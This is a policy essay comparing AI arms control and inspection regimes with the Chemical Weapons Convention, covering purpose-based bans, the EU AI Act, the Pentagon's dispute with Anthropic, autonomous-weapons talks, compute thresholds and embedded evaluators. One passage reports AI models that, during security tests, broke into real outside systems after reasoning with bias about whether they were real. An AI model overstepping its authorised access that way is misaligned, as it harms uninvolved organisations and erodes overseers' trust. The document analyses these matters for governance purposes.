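Army logistics software is easier to classify. A program that predicts which trucks will break down and how much ammunition each unit needs helps an army to kill people, but it does not choose whom to kill. The clause does not cover it, just as the Convention does not cover the fuel in a bomber. The classification becomes harder if the army extends a program that shares out scarce shells between batteries so that it also ranks targets. If the guns then fired on people without anybody's approval, the logistics program would have become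 part of a weapon. The army might have made the change in several small updates, none of which looked like building a weapon.

A general-purpose model may need no extra training to select targets. Suppose an army gives one drone footage, intercepted messages and written instructions to recommend people to attack. An officer must approve each recommendation. Whether the clause applies depends on whether a human decides, and formally one does. But if the model makes 600 recommendations in a ten-hour shift, the officer has an average of one minute for each, and an officer who approves 590 of them may be exercising very little judgment.

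Examining the model's weights would be useless in this case, because every customer uses the same ones. The evidence is in the instructions given to the model, what it is connected to, and the record of approvals. A company that runs the model on its own servers might see some of this evidence, but no outsider will see it if the army runs its own copy on a secret network.

Some security tools find a weakness in a program and then write a working attack to prove the weakness is real. A hospital that runs such a tool against its own computers has a protective purpose, like an army that tests gas masks with sarin, while a criminal who uses the same tool to shut down the hospital has a prohibited one. An army needs only a little sarin to test a mask, but a defender needs a powerful version of the tool, because a limited one would miss weaknesses that a capable attacker finds.

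The hospital's copy and the criminal's copy may be identical until somebody enters a target's address. The best available test is whether the target's owner gave permission, which an investigator can usually check only after the attack. The clause would also permit many things that victims would object to, including the theft of secrets. Governments spy on one another and would be unlikely to list espionage as a prohibited purpose.

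### Harm that nobody intended

A security tool may also break into a stranger's computers without anyone intending it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks. It found no evidence that they had goals beyond the assigned task.

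None of this would breach the illustrative clause, because the people involved intended a lawful test. The Convention has the same limit. It does not cover an accidental chlorine leak at a waterworks, which falls under safety law. The limit matters more for AI because a model carrying out a permitted task can take harmful steps that its operators neither ordered nor expected.

A rule against unintended harm has to refer to effects or to the precautions that people took. For example, the December 2025 draft in Geneva would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, even if the user has good intentions.

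### Uses and models under the EU AI Act

The European Union already bans some uses of AI, largely by purpose. Under its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, employers and schools may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The same face-reading software may therefore be illegal when an employer uses it to judge whether call-centre workers are cheerful, but legal when the employer needs it for safety.

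The Act is more precise than Article II about whose intention counts. It defines a system's "intended purpose" by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. These are easier to check than the provider's private intentions, though a company can write innocent instructions for a product it expects customers to misuse. The Act partly deals with this by banning the use of forbidden systems as well as their sale. It also does not always require bad intentions. Its ban on manipulative AI covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

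Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have separate duties that apply whatever their customers do with the models. They must document how they built the models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by training compute, must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties somewhat resemble the reporting that the Convention's schedules require.

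The Act does not apply to systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would cover the wheat drone on a farm, but not if an army used the same drone only for fighting. It would also exclude the logistics software and the target-selection system. This exemption follows from the EU's division of powers, which leaves national security to each member state. The Convention does nearly the reverse, since it binds governments and their armies first and requires governments to pass laws for everyone else. The AI Act is good evidence that legislators can write bans by purpose for companies, but not that armies would accept them.

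### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

Suppliers can also restrict purposes by contract, as Anthropic tried to do with the US military. According to a summary of the later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

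In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree to such a term, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

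A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court has reversed several rulings of this kind, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects it to rehear the case.

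Anthropic and the Pentagon both wanted a rule about purpose. Anthropic's rule named two forbidden uses, while the Pentagon's permitted "any lawful use." The Pentagon's wording is only as strict as the law, and no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so it leaves them to the general law of war and to American policy. The judges ruled that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk, which did not require them to choose between the two rules.

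The Pentagon's worry was understandable, because a supplier that can enforce its terms by cutting off the product might do so during a war. A private ban also works only while the buyer has no other supplier. Anthropic had only a contract to rely on, whereas a chemical company that refuses to sell thiodiglycol for mustard gas is supported by the Convention and usually by its own country's criminal law.

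### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a separate treaty that restricts particular arms. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the treaty's expert group adopted by consensus a report that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the definition as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

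The experts chose not to define these weapons by purpose. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded that the definition does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered such wording but not adopted it. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to the United Nations transcript. Ireland had objected that adding "designed to" would open another loophole. A state could then have argued that it designed a drone for surveillance and that the drone's ability to attack on its own was incidental.

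Defining autonomous weapons by capability is compatible with the chemical model, because the Convention also begins with what a chemical "can" do and uses purpose only afterwards to separate weapons from lawful stocks. The experts' December draft relied mainly on the existing law of war to separate lawful autonomous weapons from unlawful ones, so an autonomous weapon would be lawful by default. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition. Under the draft, armies could keep building systems with that capacity as long as they could use them legally.

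The ICRC wanted stricter limits. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a military target while the soldiers are aboard and stops being one when it returns to its usual route, which may happen before the weapon strikes. A tank does not change status in this way. The general-purpose criterion relies on people to notice when a thing's purpose changes, and the ICRC does not trust a machine to notice.

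After the experts finished, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The members decide by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked binding rules. On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

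In 2026 governments agreed on what an autonomous weapon is but put off deciding what to forbid. The delegates of 1925, by contrast, agreed that nobody should use poison gas in war, even though they could not say which chemicals were weapons.

### Whether purpose is the right test

Rules that depend on a technical detail often become outdated. The 1899 ban covered gas in projectiles but not gas in cylinders. Lamberth and Scharre also cite the old rule that a submarine had to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which left submarines vulnerable to even lightly armed ships. They contrast such rules with a 1995 protocol that forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, without limiting a laser's power. An AI rule that described the size or structure of today's models could be out of date in a few years, while a rule against using AI to attack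 people whom no human has decided to attack would still make sense for whatever replaces those models.

A ban by purpose would also allow civilian use, which accounts for most use of AI. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization". They also consider a complete ban on military AI unworkable, but think states might agree to give up particular uses.

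The protocol on lasers is only weak evidence for this. It has held so far, but Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control works best for weapons that armies do not value much. Few armies were relying on lasers to blind people, whereas many people expect AI to decide wars. Bangladesh's delegate told the Geneva experts that states restrict weapons when doing so "serves their security better than retaining them". By that standard, a ban on autonomous weapons would be much harder to make work than the ban on lasers was.

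Another objection is that trained models spread. Lamberth and Scharre noted that open versions of two leading models of the time appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals, and that a language model from Meta leaked online. Such spread makes any rule about AI harder to enforce, but it is no reason to prefer a ban on the models themselves. That ban would face the same leaks and would also stop civilian uses.

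The illustrative clause's complexity is a bigger problem. According to Lamberth and Scharre, complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. The general-purpose criterion can be complicated to apply in a factory, but on the battlefield it simply means never using poison as a weapon. Under the illustrative clause, soldiers with AI in much of their equipment would have to avoid using it in one particular way.

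Armies would also struggle to tell whether other armies had complied. Chlorine left physical evidence at Kafr Zeita, where it turned the surface of the brass valve red-brown, but a drone strike looks the same from the ground whether an officer or a program chose the victim, and the attacker can always say it was an officer. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars in which violations by one side almost always led the other to respond in kind. If neither side can tell whether the other is complying, suspicion alone could end the restraint.

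One proposal is to regulate things that outsiders can see. For example, states could ban all small armed drones instead of small drones with certain software. That would be much easier to check, but it would also outlaw drones that soldiers steer by hand, which armies now use in large numbers.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is a compromise between the two approaches. It would not cover autonomous missile defence, and it would not require anyone to judge how carefully an officer had considered each attack. If an investigator examined a captured autonomous drone and found that its software included human figures as targets, that would be strong evidence of a violation, even if the drone had never flown.

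## Whether AI developers could be declared and inspected as chemical plants are

A captured drone can prove that an army broke a ban, but only after the army has built the drone. The OPCW's declarations and inspections are meant to find violations earlier. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also bans weapons by purpose but has no inspectors, shows how such a ban can fare without these checks.

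### A ban without inspectors

From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's founding parties, ran Biopreparat, a secret network of research and production sites for biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts its staff at more than 50,000. Biopreparat produced and stockpiled enormous quantities of pathogens, including anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some for delivery by intercontinental missile.

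No protective or peaceful purpose could justify this, so the treaty plainly forbade it, but no international body had the right to visit a laboratory and ask what its cultures were for. From 1987 members were supposed to report each year on their research centres, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, and every government wrote its own report. Western governments learned how large the programme was from two defectors: Vladimir Pasechnik, who reached Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992.

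Wasil and colleagues blame the treaty's lack of verification. That is reasonable, although a government as determined as the Soviet one might have deceived inspectors too, as Syria later did. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added checks. The American ambassador argued that a cheat could still hide "significant efforts" at sites that nobody had to declare, and American officials also worried that the checks would expose commercial secrets. Anyone who proposes inspections for AI has to answer both objections. An AI project might also need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, so it would have fewer potential defectors.

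### What AI proposals take from the OPCW

Researchers who want inspectors for AI often cite the OPCW as a model. Wasil and colleagues compared the OPCW with four other security arrangements. They suggest that an AI treaty include on-site inspections, challenge inspections and continuous monitoring, with expert staff who can interpret tests of models.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping any training run above a set amount of compute. Their OPCW-style measures include declarations of data centres, audits, challenge inspections and a world registry of advanced chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 of the tools in such schemes from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are generally the least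 ready.

These works get some things about the Convention wrong. Wasil and colleagues write that it prohibits chemical weapons "except for limited uses such as medical or research purposes", but it has no such exception. A toxic chemical that a hospital holds for medicine is not a chemical weapon, and nobody may use a chemical weapon for research. Wasil and colleagues also write that inspectors look for "banned chemicals", but even sarin is lawful in a laboratory that tests gas masks. A drafter who relied on these descriptions could write an AI treaty that bans certain models and then exempts certain users, whereas the Convention's ban depends on what the holder of a chemical intends to do with it.

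Chlorine, the weapon used at Ypres, is dual-use, though Al Ramiah and colleagues write that chemical weapons themselves "are not dual-use" and that only the precursors and equipment are. They also treat the Convention largely as a way of controlling precursors, and see that as a precedent for controlling compute, a point Ansari repeats from them. But the Convention does not cap production of Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 precursors. Its one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals is a better precedent for a cap on compute, but those chemicals have almost no commercial use, while the largest AI models are their developers' main products.

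No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, though Wasil and colleagues also say that the OPCW's power to conduct them played a crucial role in its effectiveness. The OPCW has achieved its results through routine inspections, the supervised destruction of stockpiles and improvised missions such as those in Syria.

### Matching the tools

The table matches each of the OPCW's main tools with its closest proposed counterpart for AI.

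| OPCW tool | AI counterpart | What an inspector would see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules | Thresholds of training compute or tested capability | Which declared models are above the line | Capable models below the line, and what anyone intends to do with a model |
| Plant declarations | Declarations of data centres, chips and large training runs | Owners, locations, numbers of chips, stated purposes | Unregistered chips, and runs split between several providers |
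| Routine inspections | Visits to data centres to check chips, logs and models | Hardware, power use, saved versions of a model | Missing logs, copies of the weights elsewhere, later uses |
| Managed access | Confidential tests on protected hardware | The result of an agreed test | The weights, the training data and anything the test did not cover |
| Challenge inspections | Short-notice visits to suspected data centres | An undeclared cluster of chips | Training spread over many small sites, and files deleted before the visit |

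Declarations would be the easiest part to set up. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long so they can bill for it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose registering every advanced chip when it leaves the factory, with its owner, location and declared purpose. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023, so a registry could start at a few sites.

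A company could split up a training run to avoid declaring it. Ansari cites an analysis of BLOOM, an older language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the work as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. A small multipurpose chemical plant can also stay below every threshold, but it is on one site, where a visitor could see all its products. The 58 jobs could be spread across cloud companies in different countries, and nobody would notice unless the companies shared their records.

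### A visit to a data centre

Ansari considers physical inspection one of the few checks ready for use. Suppose a developer called Birch declares a data centre with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of that speed. The centre then performs about 7 × 10²³ operations a day. Birch has also declared one training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 72 days.

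An inspector examining a 100-day period therefore has 28 days to account for. In that time the centre could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a second model above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Birch says it used the centre to answer customers' questions on those days.

At Alder Chemicals, the imaginary plant described earlier, inspectors could compare the records with the thiodiglycol in the tanks. Computing leaves no material to measure once it is finished, so at Birch they would have to rely on records. Software can help. In one set of experiments that Ansari describes, programs distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, based on power use, network traffic and similar signs. But nobody has systematically tested these programs against a company trying to fool them.

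Small errors would also matter. If Birch's chips actually averaged 45% of their top speed, the centre would have performed another 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the 100 days, almost enough to train a third model at the EU threshold.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report three measures: how they divide their compute between uses, how much AI research AI performs, and how well staff oversee the actions of AI agents. An inspector at Birch would want the first. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

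Engineers have ideas for checking a training log more rigorously. In one method, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training. The inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training from the first and checks whether it produces the second. This would tie the log to a particular model, but is still at the research stage. Another idea is a tamper-resistant meter in each chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years before enough chips have them.

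Even from a perfect log, inspectors would learn little about purpose, because an army may not need to retrain an ordinary model to put it to a forbidden use. Birch could also copy the weights to another country an hour after the inspectors left.

An inspector could test a model without seeing it, which would protect trade secrets. Some chips have a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot see into. The developer would load the model there, the chip would run a test agreed by both sides, and the inspector would receive only the signed result. According to Ansari, this did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, whereas large training runs use hundreds or thousands.

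Such a test would also detect only what the inspector was looking for, much as the OPCW's sample tests at American plants would miss epibatidine. Testing an AI model for knowledge of nerve agents would not show whether it was good at choosing targets.

Large secret data centres might be easier to find than secret chemical plants. Birch's centre would draw around 25 megawatts, or a little over a kilowatt per chip including cooling, and satellites can detect the heat. Inspectors could then ask to go in, but they might not find AI training there, because other work, such as climate simulation, also uses a lot of power. Start-ups have also trained smaller models on computers on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. In one case the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this method can produce the most capable models, but if it can, there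 may be no single building to inspect.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold would decide which developers must declare anything. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari found that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent way to check them. Ansari also mentions a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, because the computing power used for leading models has grown quickly.

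That proposal has looked much worse since December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same and added that people often overestimate the figure. A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of that year's models from a leading developer.

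The statement covers only "most" of the models, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded 10²⁶. The statement also does not show how many of the models would fall below the EU's present line of 10²⁵. But outsiders who could use the models every day still overestimated how much computing had gone into them, so a regulator would need declarations or access to the records.

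Any fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated as developers find more efficient methods. Suppose that each year they need only a third as much computing to reach the same ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. Birch's 20,000 chips would need 145 days to perform the 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, about 2,000 chips could train an equally able model in about 160 days. Agreements that monitor only the largest clusters could therefore soon miss dangerous work on smaller ones. The OPCW's thresholds do not become outdated in this way, because the lethal dose of sarin is the same as it was in 1938.

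Developers can also get around a threshold deliberately. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Improving an existing model with extra training typically takes less than 1% of the original computing, an amount that would be very hard for a regulator to track.

A threshold could instead depend on what a model can do. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, where lower is better. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific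 problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

Direct tests can underestimate a model's abilities if inspectors limit how much computing it uses. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model tested could finish it without a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With a smaller budget, the same models would have looked safer than they were. A treaty would have to specify how long and how hard inspectors should test, and require more effort as computing became cheaper.

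If developers had to declare models only on release, inspectors would not know about unreleased ones. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released, from August, September and November, and that the November model was a marked improvement on the company's best public model. The OPCW already requires companies to declare some production in advance, and an AI treaty could similarly require developers to declare large training runs before they begin.

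Compute thresholds can still be useful despite these problems, since the OPCW's tonnage thresholds are crude too. But an AI threshold would need revising far more often than the Convention's schedules. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts review it regularly, and that regulators have the power to change it quickly.

### Why AI may be harder to inspect than chemistry

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology can make it hard to control through inspections. If its military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need a lot of access to tell them apart. If it is also in use throughout a country's armed forces and economy, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. When both are true, which they call the "dead zone", no inspection is both intrusive enough to catch cheating and discreet enough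 for governments to accept.

They judge the first condition by four attributes and the second by two. The table applies these attributes to chemical weapons and general-purpose AI, and divides the range of uses into military and civilian.

| Attribute | Chemical weapons | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | Distinct for a gas shell, but chlorine looks the same anywhere | A military copy can be identical to a civilian one |
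| Development | Much of the equipment is shared, though nerve agents need unusual precautions | Largely the same chips and methods |
| Deployment | Filled munitions and trained crews | Often ordinary servers |
| Speed of conversion | Quick for chlorine, slower for nerve agents | As quick as changing the instructions |
| Military uses | Few, in specialised units | Many, from repairs to targeting |
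| Civilian uses | Most of industry | A growing share of the economy |
| Cost of one more unit | Raw materials and labour | Almost nothing for a copy |

Chemical weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian chemicals but are a small part of most militaries. For such technologies, Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. The Convention roughly follows this pattern, reserving its strictest rules for a few Schedule 1 facilities. Because the chemical industry is so widespread, inspections can expose trade secrets, which is why the Convention needs managed access, but an inspector at a pesticide factory learns almost nothing about the host country's tanks or submarines.

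General-purpose AI falls in the dead zone on nearly every row. An inspector who checked an army's AI systems for forbidden targeting software might also learn how the army plans supplies, reads satellite pictures and defends its networks. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all those in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons.

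The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only 24 cases, and the theory deliberately sets politics aside. A technology's place in an army can also change. Gas was a routine weapon for the armies of 1918, but by the time diplomats agreed on inspections it was confined to specialised units, partly because governments had already renounced its use. The result also depends on what a treaty covers. AI as a whole is widespread, but only a few companies train the largest models, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. An agreement about those training runs might fall outside the dead zone, though it would restrict how powerful models become, not what people use them for.

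### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some developers have begun to invite inspectors in without a treaty. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of its own employees. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

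*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require the removal of certain sensitive information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

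METR's stay at Anthropic had already begun in August, and its results came out in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including figures on training compute. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

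In some ways, METR's examination of the company went well beyond a routine OPCW inspection of a chemical plant, which usually lasts a few days at most and ends in a confidential report. METR had time to study how the company worked, and it published its findings.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose this and to describe how far its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing but could not check the reasoning behind the main estimate. Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, redactions in the pilot removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.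 The pilot concerned the risk of AI agents escaping control, and evidence about that probably reveals less to competitors than evidence about the speed of a company's research.

Inside access can still reveal things that a published declaration would not. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR could read, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was arguably true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

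Some evidence also suggests that access has not made METR timid. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the reliance on a staff survey, partly because the sample was too small.

The main weakness of these arrangements is that they are voluntary. The developer picks the evaluator and agrees the scope, and a developer with something to hide need not invite anyone, as Biopreparat would not have. An OPCW inspector arrives under a treaty that the company's government has accepted, and reports to an organisation that can take a violation to its members. When Anthropic redacts evidence, no international body receives the full version. The evaluators also study the developer rather than its customers, so they would be unlikely to discover that an army was using a model to choose targets.

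### What AI companies would gain and lose

AI companies, like chemical companies before them, can protect their reputations by accepting inspections, which give companies that behave well a way to prove it. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable, and it has signed a White House accord in which companies promise to work with independent evaluators.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than it was for chemistry. A chemical company can usually let inspectors check its tanks without revealing its recipes. Anthropic cites compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information, but an inspector would need both to apply a compute threshold. However, after OpenAI published its loss figures, Kaplan released Anthropic's in return, which suggests that companies may disclose more if their rivals do.

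A limit on AI would also cost companies much more than the chemical weapons ban did. A solvent manufacturer lost almost nothing by giving up mustard gas, but an AI developer that stopped at a compute threshold might be giving up its next flagship product. AI developers also have armies as customers. Chemical companies dealt with governments that were negotiating to give up chemical weapons, while the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier after the company insisted on forbidding two military uses.

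Governments could recreate the commercial pressure that helped the Convention by agreeing not to sell advanced chips to countries outside an AI treaty. This might be a stronger incentive than the Convention's trade restrictions, because so few factories can make the chips. The incentive would weaken if other countries learned to make them, which Ansari thinks could happen between about 2032 and 2036. That is uncomfortably close to when tamper-resistant meters might be in wide use.

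Established companies might also welcome rules that burden newcomers more than themselves. Ansari warns that large AI firms could gain too much influence over a body that controls access to computing. A high threshold would exempt most small developers, but also those efficient enough to build capable models with less computing.

Leaders of two rival companies have nevertheless asked for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on slowing the most advanced development. Pachocki suggested that each company promise not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A company that stops at such a limit falls behind any rival that secretly continues, and for now it would have to trust the loss figures its rival reports.
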